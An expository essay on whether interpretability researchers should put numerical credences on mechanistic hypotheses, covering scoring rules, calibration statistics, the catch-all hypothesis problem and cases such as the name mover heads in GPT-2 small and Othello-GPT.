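# Putting probabilities on hypotheses in exploratory interpretability research

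## Credences, calibration and scoring rules

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets its millions or billions of weights, and nobody designs the procedures those weights carry out. Researchers have to discover these procedures after training. They examine the network, guess what some part of it does, and test the guess by experiment. Such a guess is a mechanistic hypothesis, a claim about which internal parts or computations produce a behaviour. Researchers form many of these hypotheses, and most turn out to be wrong.

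Some researchers write a probability beside a hypothesis before they test it. This number is their credence, or degree of belief that the hypothesis is true. In weather forecasting, the idea dates back to at least 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every prediction (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, *Calibration of Probabilities*, 1976).

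People disagree about whether interpretability researchers should put numerical probabilities on their hypotheses. Supporters argue that numbers expose errors, which lets researchers learn from them. "This component probably copies names" is compatible with any outcome, but a researcher who gives twenty such claims an 80% probability each and sees nine come true has evidence of overconfidence. Critics argue that readers can mistake a hunch for a measurement when it is written as a number. After ten minutes with a few plots, a researcher may have no basis for choosing between 60% and 75%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind advises thinking in likelihoods without writing numbers down, while in some 2026 papers researchers fixed their predictions before the data existed and scored them afterwards.

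### What interpretability researchers do

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head's attention to an earlier position is the weight it places on that position. After the last layer, the model assigns each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

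Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering a neural network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Researchers can look for information in the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept (say, whether a sentence is in French) from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

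Researchers intervene on the network to learn what it does use. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces a component's activations with those it computes on another input. Suppose a model is answering a question about the capital of France. If patching in a component's activations from a question about the capital of Italy changes the answer from Paris to Rome, then that component carries information about the country. A set of components that together perform a task is called a circuit.

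Attention heads and single neurons are awkward units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small two-layer networks trained to reproduce a larger network's activations as a combination of many features, most of which are off at any moment. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, so that "this feature stands for legal language" becomes a testable hypothesis. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

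The running example is a fairly simple hypothesis about attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

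Wang and colleagues then tested the heads one at a time with path patching, which restricts the substitution to a chosen route through the network. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the output, using what the same head computes on a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing the contributions of three heads in the late layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads placed an average attention of 0.59 on the correct name. Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads and hypothesised that they attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to.

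In the first of two follow-up tests, across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). The second test simulated each head attending perfectly to a given name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass this check, and it was above 95% for all three heads and under 20% for an average head.

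### Exploring, confirming and forecasting

Exploratory research looks for hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. Wang and colleagues were exploring when they searched the heads and looked at attention patterns, and moved towards confirmation when they computed the copy score. A fully confirmatory version would have begun with a preregistration, a dated record that set a pass mark such as a copy score above 80%. Preregistration would have changed little with results as lopsided as 95% against 20%. But if the score had been 55%, a researcher without a pass mark could have called it either a success or a failure.

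Sharkey and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers propose a function for a component, design an experiment to test it and revise the proposal. They note that papers usually present only the final description, so readers can't count the proposals that failed. They also write that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and they list explanations that looked convincing but later failed. In one case, people interpreting a direction in the activations of the language model BERT found dramatically different meanings in it depending on which dataset the examples came from. Writing down credences during the loop would at least leave a record of it.

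A credence in a mechanism differs from a forecast of a result, which is a probability for what a specified experiment will show. The two are easily confused because the one feeds into the other. If H is the hypothesis and R the result, then

P(R) = P(R | H) · P(H) + P(R | not H) · P(not H)

Suppose a researcher gives 60% to the claim that a certain head copies names. She thinks a head that copies names has a 90% chance of passing the copy-score test, and any other head has a 10% chance. (These numbers are invented.) Her forecast of a pass should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the head passes, her credence in the mechanism should rise to 0.54/0.58, or about 93%. The same arithmetic explains why some evidence should barely change a credence. Researchers commonly interpret a feature or direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but Sharkey and colleagues report that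 this often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. Suppose a plausible story turns up for 80% of meaningful directions and 70% of arbitrary ones. Finding one should then raise a 30% credence that a direction is meaningful to only 33%.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the copying. Someone who was 95% sure that the three heads copy names, and equally sure that the model would fail without them, would have been right about the mechanism but badly wrong about the experiment. The forecast should also have included a credence that nothing else in the network could do the copying. If that credence were 60%, the forecast of failure would drop from 95% to about 57%.

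Forecasts of results are practical because the experiment settles them, often on the same day. Claims about mechanisms are harder to settle, because someone has to decide afterwards, by a stated rule, whether the claim counts as true. For example, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) re-examined the same heads with a method that estimates a head's function from its weights. It classified all three as name copiers, but also found that each implements many other relations. The claim that these heads copy names was therefore true, but the claim that copying names is what they are for was at best incomplete. A researcher who had put 90% on some loose wording between the two would have no clear result to learn from.

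Loose wording can also be a problem in forecasts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was 79.7% accurate on the same task for which Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The higher figure counts every case in which the model ranks the correct name above the other name, even if it ranks a third word first. A forecast that "the model gets at least 90% right" therefore needs to specify the prompts and the measure.

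### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once a set of claims has settled, one can score the probabilities. Let p be the probability that a person stated for a claim and let y be the outcome, 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. For N claims the Brier score is the mean squared difference:

B = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

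The score goes back to a three-page article from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned that under existing schemes forecasters could raise their marks by "hedging", that is, by announcing something other than what they expected. He illustrated his remedy with ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts earned 0.19. Always saying 30% would have earned 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures. On the scale in use today they are 0.095 and 0.21.)

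The remedy works because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a person who states their real credence gets the best expected score. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a researcher's real credence in a claim is p and she states q instead. By her own lights the claim comes true with probability p, costing her (1 − q)², and fails with probability 1 − p, costing her q². Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

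The term p(1 − p) reflects her own uncertainty, and her report doesn't affect it. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence, and misstating it raises the expected penalty by the square of the misstatement.

Squaring the distance between probability and outcome gives a researcher a reason to state her real credence. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tried to beat his system with only zeros and ones was fooling only himself, but that strategy would work if the score were the plain distance. A researcher with credence p who stated q would then expect a score of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p). When p is above 50%, this falls in a straight line as q rises to 1, so she would get the best expected score by claiming certainty. With a real credence of 70%, she would expect 0.42 if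 she stated it and 0.30 if she claimed certainty. Under the Brier score she would expect 0.21 and 0.30, so stating her real credence is better.

The other widely used rule is the logarithmic score. If you report credence q in a claim, the penalty is −ln q if the claim turns out true and −ln(1 − q) if it turns out false. This rule is also proper, because if your actual credence is p, the expected penalty −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) has slope −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) in q, which is zero only at q = p. The two rules mostly agree for moderate probabilities but differ near certainty.

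| Stated probability | Brier, claim true | Brier, claim false | Log, claim true | Log, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The Brier score gives nearly the same penalty to a researcher who was 99% sure of something false as to one who was 99.9% sure. The logarithmic penalty is about half again as large at 99.9% as at 99%, and it is infinite at 100%, so a single mistake made with complete certainty makes the researcher's average penalty infinite too. The right choice depends on how people will use the numbers. The logarithmic score is appropriate where somebody may switch off a safety check because of a 99.9% credence. For day-to-day guesses about attention heads, where surprises like the backup heads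 are common, the Brier score is more forgiving and easier to read.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misstate a credence on a given question, provided the person cares about their average score. It does not stop people from choosing easy questions, and if only the top scorer in a group wins a prize, exaggerating credences can improve a person's chance of winning. The score on a single settled claim also cannot show whether a stated 33% came from careful analysis or a guess.

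### Murphy's split, and how to be calibrated and useless

A single average conceals two different abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims that a calibrated person puts at 70%, about 70% come true. Resolution is the extent to which a person's probabilities separate what happens from what does not. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score breaks into parts that correspond to them. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it in this form:

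B = REL − RES + UNC

To compute the parts, sort the claims into groups that share a stated probability P. Let n be the size of a group, h its hit rate (the fraction that came true), and ō the overall rate at which claims came true. Then

REL = Σ (n/N)(h − P)²
RES = Σ (n/N)(h − ō)²
UNC = ō(1 − ō)

REL (reliability) measures miscalibration, so despite its name it should be small. RES (resolution) should be large. UNC (uncertainty) depends only on the questions and is the same for everyone who answers them. The formula follows from the algebra of the propriety proof. Within a group, the average squared error is (P − h)² + h(1 − h). Averaging the first term over the groups gives REL. Averaging the second gives the variation within groups, which is the total variation (UNC) minus the variation between groups (RES).

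In an invented example, three researchers each forecast whether the same ten attention heads will have copy scores above 80%. Four heads pass. Ana gives five heads an 80% chance of passing, and three of them pass. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one passes. Ben gives every head a 40% chance. Chloe gives five heads a 100% chance, and four of them pass. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and none passes.

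Ana's overall hit rate is 0.4, so UNC = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her 80% group has a hit rate of 0.6 and her 20% group a hit rate of 0.2, so REL = 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02, and RES = 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Her Brier score is therefore REL − RES + UNC = 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Scoring her forecasts directly gives the same result. The 80% group has three squared errors of 0.04 and two of 0.64, and the 20% group has one of 0.64 and four of 0.04. These add up to 2.20 over ten forecasts, an average of 0.22.

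| | REL (low is good) | RES (high is good) | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chloe | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he gave each head a 40% chance of passing and 40% of them passed. But if a colleague had time to study only three of the ten heads, Ben's forecasts wouldn't help them choose. Chloe has the worst calibration of the three but the best Brier score by a wide margin, because her forecasts do well at separating the heads that passed from those that failed. Her logarithmic score is infinite because she gave a 100% chance to one head that failed. If she had given that head 99%, her score would have been 0.58, better than Ana's 0.64 and Ben's 0.67.

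Meteorologists have long known about forecasters like Ben. Brier wrote that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) repeats the observation that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. An even easier method than Ben's is to toss a coin for each claim to decide whether to word it positively or negatively. Half the claims will then come true in the long run, so a forecaster who gives each one 50% will be calibrated.

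Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, who work on verifying weather forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can improve reliability afterwards, but not resolution. Siegert's version of the split replaces each stated probability with the hit rate of its group and then scores again. Ana's 80% becomes 60%, and her Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.20. That difference of 0.02 equals REL. RES is the difference between the corrected 0.20 and the 0.24 that a person would score by always stating the overall rate.

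Ben does know something useful, the overall rate. In exploratory work, nobody knows that rate in advance. If most researchers believe that half of their guesses about SAE features are right, but only a tenth are, someone who says 10% every time is better informed than the rest. That person's Brier score would be 0.09, which looks better than Chloe's 0.12 but reflects no ability to tell one guess from another. The score is low because UNC is only 0.09 on such questions. Brier scores from different sets of questions are comparable only if one also reports how a simple fallback would have scored on each set. Siegert adds that the overall average is often too weak a fallback. For attention heads, a stronger one might be a rule of thumb such as "late-layer heads that attend to names usually copy them".

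With ten claims, the parts of the split are also mostly noise. A perfectly calibrated forecaster using Ana's two probabilities would still have an average REL of 0.032 on ten claims, by chance. Ana's 0.02 is below that, so it gives no reason to think she is miscalibrated. Her resolution could also be luck. If the four passing heads were assigned to her two groups at random, the 80% group would get three or more of them about 26% of the time. The corresponding chance for Chloe's groups is about 2%. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* concludes that, in general, a split computed from a sample overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve. Finely graded probabilities make this worse. If Ana had given ten different numbers, every group would contain one claim, every hit rate would be 0 or 1, and the "recalibrated" forecasts would be perfect. A researcher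 who plans to compute the split should choose a few broad categories beforehand.

### How many predictions a calibration claim needs

For n independent claims with a true hit rate h, the standard error of the observed hit rate is √(h(1 − h)/n). With 20 claims and a true hit rate of 70%, this is √(0.21/20), or about 0.10. A calibrated person who states 70% twenty times expects 14 hits but could easily get anywhere from 10 to 18. An observed rate of 60% or 80% on twenty claims is therefore almost no evidence about calibration.

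Distinguishing a hit rate of 70% from one of 60% at two standard errors requires a standard error of 0.05. That takes 0.21/0.0025 = 84 claims if the standard error is calculated at 70%, or 96 if it is calculated at 60%. With roughly 90 claims, the observed hit rate of someone whose real rate is 60% will fall beyond the two-standard-error line only about half the time. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 170 claims. These must all be claims given a probability of 70%, so a researcher who spreads her forecasts over five probability categories needs five times as many to check each category this closely.

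Interpretability forecasts are also rarely independent. Five predictions about one circuit may all rest on the same hypothesis and fail together. If 20 forecasts come in four clusters of five, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the hit rate triples. The 20 forecasts then carry about as much information as seven independent ones, and the standard error is 0.18.

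Large calibration errors show up after far fewer forecasts than small ones. Suppose a researcher states 90% ten times and only five of the claims come true. A calibrated person would have a chance of under 0.2% of getting five or fewer right, so ten forecasts are enough to establish that something is wrong. A few dozen predictions can reveal gross overconfidence but can't distinguish a good forecaster from a very good one, so it makes sense for a single researcher who settles about that many claims a year to look for gross overconfidence.

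### Overconfidence in the laboratory

Early calibration experiments give reason to expect overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to 1976. In a typical design, the subject saw a question with two answers (is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?), chose one, and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that the choice was right. The experimenters gathered many responses, sorted them into ranges such as 60% to 69%, and plotted the proportion correct in each range against the average stated probability. A calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. In most tasks the points lay below it, meaning that people were right less often than they said. People also behaved as though they could make much finer distinctions in their uncertainty than they could.

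In a different task, experimenters asked people to give a range for an unknown quantity, such as the population of a country. People were told to set the range so that they thought the true value had only a 1% chance of falling below it and a 1% chance of falling above it. If people are calibrated, about 2% of true values fall outside such ranges, but in the studies under review 20% to 50% did. Interpretability researchers could do the same exercise by stating, before an ablation, a range that they are almost certain will contain the drop in the logit difference. For the Name Mover Heads, they could easily have set the low end of the range above the measured drop of 5%.

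The reviewers themselves raised some of the weaknesses in these experiments. Most results pool many subjects, although calibration is a property of individuals. A short list of questions may also contain a few that mislead nearly everyone, which makes good calibration on those questions impossible (one of their examples is whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia). At the time, nobody knew how the various measures of calibration behave in small samples. Later work, summarised in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, found that the amount of overconfidence depends on how one asks for the probabilities and what they are about, and that general-knowledge questions produce rather a lot of it.

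Overconfidence is also not universal. Weather forecasters in the 1976 review were quite well calibrated after years of attaching probabilities to daily forecasts, and a few of the studies found that other people improved somewhat with practice. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers with the forecasters as groups that show little or no overconfidence, and notes that all three get regular feedback on their judgments. Feedback may not be the only reason, since people who judge probabilities well may be more likely to choose these occupations and stay in them. Still, an interpretability researcher who forecasts the results of her own experiments can get feedback nearly as promptly as a weather forecaster, several times a week if she likes. For her credences in mechanisms, she may wait years for an answer, and the answer may then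 depend on how she worded the claim.

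## Neel Nanda's advice to think in likelihoods without writing numbers

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind and had supervised more than twenty papers, set out his research method for newcomers. He divides a project into stages with different aims. After choosing a problem, the researcher explores it to gain information, often without knowing which questions to ask. The understanding stage begins once she has specific hypotheses to test. In the last stage, distillation, she compresses the findings into a few claims, gathers evidence that would persuade a sceptic, and writes up the work. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a clear hypothesis while they are still exploring.

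Nanda thinks the usual picture of hypothesis testing can be misleading during exploration, because it assumes that one can list all the hypotheses. At that stage, he thinks most of the probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet". He still finds it helpful to take two hypotheses and ask how likely a piece of evidence was under each. In the understanding stage, he asks this to avoid checking only whether his favourite hypothesis predicted the result, since a rival may have predicted it just as well. But he considers it "generally overkill" to put explicit numbers on everything.

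Nanda doesn't argue at length for leaving out the numbers, but the rest of his advice suggests reasons to do so. He judges exploration by how much information it yields per unit of time, and he recommends making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough. He thinks believing something false for a while does little harm, provided the researcher moves fast and keeps trying to falsify it. A guess that she will test and drop within a few hours hardly needs a probability.

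Nanda also worries about researchers getting attached to their hypotheses. He thinks people fail at exploration mainly by settling on one or two ideas and missing what is really going on. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he described the right attitude as "strong beliefs weakly held". A researcher should be able to come up with several hypotheses in five minutes, and should assume that they are probably all wrong. The hypotheses are still useful, because it is hard to notice surprises without some idea of what is going on. Numbers may not make attachment worse, since writing 30% beside a favourite idea could just as well remind a researcher that the idea is probably wrong.

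Nanda advises researchers to write down what they expect and why they like an idea, and to review this afterwards, since people usually become confident before their intuitions are reliable. His disagreement with those who write a probability beside each guess is therefore fairly narrow. A prediction in words can be enough to show that an idea failed, but it can't be used to check calibration.

### An answer that was not on the list

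One of Nanda's projects shows why he allows so much for unexpected results. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves alone, and found that they could read the board position from its activations. A linear probe, which looks for a direction in the activations that represents a given fact (say, a black piece on a certain square), had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for a more complex, non-linear probe. When Li and colleagues used the non-linear probe to edit the activations, the network made moves that were legal on the edited board. The network therefore seemed to store the board in a non-linear form, which would have been a problem for a field whose methods mostly look for directions.

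In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes his beliefs at this point in words. His prior favoured a linear representation of some simpler features, from which the probe computed the board state, but the editing results felt like "moderate evidence" for the non-linear view. He then spent about 20 hours looking inside the network. One neuron responded to a white piece on D1 together with a black piece on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse colours on even-numbered moves. The network represented which pieces belonged to the current player. Since the players alternate, the direction that stands for "black" on one move stands for "white" on the next, and a linear probe trained on all moves together can't find that direction. Linear probes that Nanda trained separately on odd and even moves were almost perfectly accurate.

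Suppose a researcher had listed two hypotheses, a linear and a non-linear representation of black and white, and had divided 100% between them. The probe results would have made her nearly certain of the non-linear one, which was false. A broader hypothesis that didn't name the features in advance would have served her better. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had pre-registered such a hypothesis, predicting that the probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, believed the representation was truly non-linear.

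### The catch-all problem

Philosophers call "something nobody has thought of yet" the catch-all hypothesis. It causes trouble for anyone who calculates credences with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let A and B be two named hypotheses, C the catch-all and E the evidence. Then

P(A | E) = P(E | A) · P(A) / [P(E | A) · P(A) + P(E | B) · P(B) + P(E | C) · P(C)]

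The likelihood of A is P(E | A), the probability of the evidence if A is true. The rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, including the catch-all.

In an invented example, a researcher finds an attention head that attends to names. She gives 30% to the hypothesis that the head copies names to the output (A), 10% to the hypothesis that it only marks where names occur (B), and 60% to the catch-all. She ablates the head, and the correct name's logit falls. She would have given this result an 80% chance under A and a 20% chance under B. She doesn't know how likely it was under the catch-all, so she tries two values.

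| Hypothesis | Before the evidence | Likelihood | After, if the catch-all's likelihood is 10% | After, if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies names | 30% | 80% | 75% | 32% |
| B: marks names | 10% | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| Catch-all | 60% | unknown | 19% | 65% |

The probability of A is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.02 + 0.06) = 0.75 in one case and 0.24/(0.24 + 0.02 + 0.48) = 0.32 in the other. She should be fairly confident that the head copies names in the first case and think that something else is probably going on in the second, but she doesn't have the number that would tell her which case applies.

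The probability of B falls whatever the missing likelihood is, and the probability of A rises unless that likelihood is 90% or more. The odds of A against B are always 12 to 1 (0.24 to 0.02), because the catch-all enters only the denominator, which A and B share. But the probability of A could be anything from 28% to 92%. She would get 92% by leaving the catch-all out, which amounts to assuming that no other explanation could have produced the evidence.

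She can't find the missing number by thinking harder about the catch-all. As the philosopher Wesley Salmon explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, it is hardly a hypothesis, because it stands for every hypothesis that nobody is taking seriously, including those nobody has conceived. Some of these would make the evidence certain, but she needs the average probability of the evidence across all of them, and Salmon argues that estimating it would require guessing the future history of science. His example is the nineteenth-century physicists who compared the wave and particle theories of light without seriously asking how probable their observations would be if both theories were wrong. Neither theory could explain why certain gases absorb light of very specific colours. The explanation involved the structure of atoms, and it helped to overthrow classical physics.

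Statisticians had already argued about this in an exchange published in 1962, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints. George Barnard told Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list is complete, and that it never is. Savage answered that one can always add a catch-all, "something else", to the list. He admitted that its likelihood would be vague, but thought the method workable as long as one could honestly consider "something else" rather improbable. When the catch-all is improbable, its exact likelihood matters little. If the researcher gives it a prior probability of 1% and keeps A three times as probable as B, A ends at 92% if the catch-all's likelihood is 10%, and at 91% if it is 80%. But Nanda puts most of the probability on the catch-all, so he doesn't meet Savage's condition.

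Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, held instead that a calculated probability describes only the hypotheses on the list, assuming nothing new turns up, and that a new hypothesis can be added when somebody thinks of it. Barnard replied that probabilities based on different lists then can't be compared. If a researcher gives one head a one-third chance of copying names after considering two alternatives, and another head the same chance after considering five, she has no reason to treat the two claims alike. Egon Pearson remarked that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional but have forgotten it by the time they reach the answer.

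The history of science gives some guidance on how much probability the catch-all should get. Salmon reports Abner Shimony's argument that science has proved difficult and frustrating, so explicitly proposed hypotheses deserve fairly low probabilities and the catch-all a fairly high one. In *Vindication*, Shimony conceded to a critic that his a priori arguments for his wider theory had weaknesses, but this point rests on experience. Salmon adds that scientists have often had to choose between theories before anyone had conceived the one that eventually succeeded. Philosophers of science now discuss this as the problem of unconceived alternatives, a name Kyle Stanford gave it.

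The leading explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, has been superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into the same ones. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped establish this view, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. He retrained InceptionV1, an early image network, with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. He now thinks most neurons that seem to do several jobs began with one job and developed the others from it, like a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

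Nanda disagrees because he thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). If Cammarata is right, the cat-and-car neuron was much weaker evidence for superposition than it seemed, because explanations that few people were considering also made such neurons likely.

The catch-all problem is the best argument for Nanda's position, but it doesn't favour words over numbers. A researcher who concludes in words that the head "now looks like a name copier" has also made an assumption about the catch-all, and her colleagues will find it harder to spot. The problem is a reason not to calculate a precise credence from a short list of hypotheses. A person can also judge how credible a claim is without such a calculation, and scoring would show how good those judgments are.

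### Living with the missing number

The simplest response is to give the catch-all an explicit share of the probability. A 2023 questionnaire about a maze-solving network included a catch-all option, "something weirder". The named hypotheses then divide the remaining probability, and a new hypothesis can take its share from the catch-all without changing the others' probabilities. Past projects can help set the size of the catch-all's share. Salmon suggests treating the prior probability of a hypothesis as a rough estimate of how often hypotheses of its kind succeed. A researcher who logs her guesses could similarly count how often the right answer was missing from her first list. If it was missing in 12 of 20 projects, 60% is a sensible starting point for the catch-all.

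This doesn't supply the missing likelihood. Once the researcher thinks of the new hypothesis, she also has to decide how probable she would have considered it before seeing the evidence. That is awkward because the evidence probably led her to the hypothesis, so the two will naturally fit well.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over nineteenth-century physicists because they can run the same test on other parts of the network. For example, Wang and colleagues found that an average head has a low copy score, which gives some idea of how a head with an unknown function would score. In the Inside View interview, Nanda complains that people often call a number large without checking it against a random baseline. However, a baseline probably underestimates the catch-all's likelihood, because researchers test a head that already looks interesting, and an unknown mechanism that makes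 it attend to names might also help it pass the test.

The researcher can also report a range. If the catch-all's likelihood could be anywhere between 10% and 80%, the probability of A is between 32% and 75%. If she is also unsure whether the catch-all's prior probability should be 40% or 80%, the range becomes 16% to 84%. Salmon notes that some philosophers would treat prior probabilities as intervals, and others go further and replace a person's single probability distribution with a set of them. Kyburg, in *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, concedes that this is not Bayesian in the usual sense. Most Bayesians want people to start from one coherent distribution, because that guarantees that the odds expressing their beliefs are fair.

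A range shows how uncertain the researcher is and helps identify experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a second, independent test has the same likelihoods as the first and also favours A. The range for A goes from 32–75% to 33–95%. The lower end hardly moves because both results may have been as likely under the catch-all as under A. But if the researcher can argue that the second result had at most a 10% chance under the catch-all, the lower end rises to 79%. This is why surprising predictions are valuable. Salmon's example is the wave theory's prediction of a bright spot in the centre of a round object's shadow, which nobody would expect from everyday experience. Nanda also tested a surprising prediction in his work on Othello-GPT. He reversed a single coordinate for one square, and the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. He calls this the weakest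 part of his investigation, though, because it needed some tuning and he looked only at individual cases.

Ranges can't be scored with the Brier score, which needs one number, and no outcome can show that "between 16% and 84%" was wrong. Readers may also want a single figure. Cammarata removed a rough score for how interpretable neurons are from his essay, but early reviewers felt unanchored without it, so he included one and warned readers not to rely on it too heavily. Rounding to a few broad categories is a milder compromise, and research on geopolitical forecasting has measured how much information it loses.

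The response closest to Nanda's own practice is to compare hypotheses only with each other. Salmon divides Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B, and the catch-all drops out:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] · [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

In the example, A was three times as probable as B before the ablation, and the result was four times as likely under A as under B, so the odds are now 12 to 1 in favor of A. The factor of four is the likelihood ratio. A researcher can report it alone and let readers combine it with their own priors, which helps when colleagues disagree about how plausible A was before the ablation.

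But a likelihood ratio isn't enough to decide whether to believe A. The odds can be 12 to 1 for A over B while there is a 65% chance that both are wrong. Salmon accepts this because he thinks scientists are in practice always choosing between rival theories. That is less true of a researcher deciding whether to build a safety tool on the claim that a head copies names. Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who reprinted the 1962 exchange, adds that a ratio of 10 or 50 doesn't mean the same thing in every case, and that the ratio can favour one hypothesis even when there is no good evidence for either.

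Likelihood ratios also favor explanations tailored to the data. Michael Lew, commenting on the same exchange, imagines ten coin tosses and the hypothesis that the observed sequence had to happen. Its likelihood is 1, while a fair coin gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the ratio favors the absurd hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. Only a low prior or a fresh set of tosses counts against it. Similarly, if an interpretability researcher invents a story after looking at the plots, asking "which hypothesis made this likelier?" is a poor guide unless she asks it about new data.

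More evidence doesn't necessarily help, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows mathematically that, as evidence accumulates, the probability of a true hypothesis very probably approaches 1 and the probability of a false one approaches 0. But this helps only if the true hypothesis is on the list. The researcher who considered only black and white on the Othello board would have become more confident in her mistake as she analysed more games.

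Finally, she can forecast the result of the experiment and leave the mechanism open. The logit will either fall by a stated amount or it won't, so no outcome is left out. If she calculates the forecast from her hypotheses, she still needs a likelihood for the catch-all. The chance of a fall is 0.26 plus 0.6 times that likelihood, which gives 32% for a likelihood of 10% and 74% for one of 80%. But she can instead start from how often similar ablations have had such an effect. Such questions suit the direction Nanda's team has taken. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which they could measure progress by empirical feedback.

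A successful forecast may reveal little about the mechanism. Someone could have correctly predicted that a non-linear probe would beat a linear one on Othello-GPT while still wrongly believing that the network represents each piece as black or white.

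## The maze-solving network predictions of 2023

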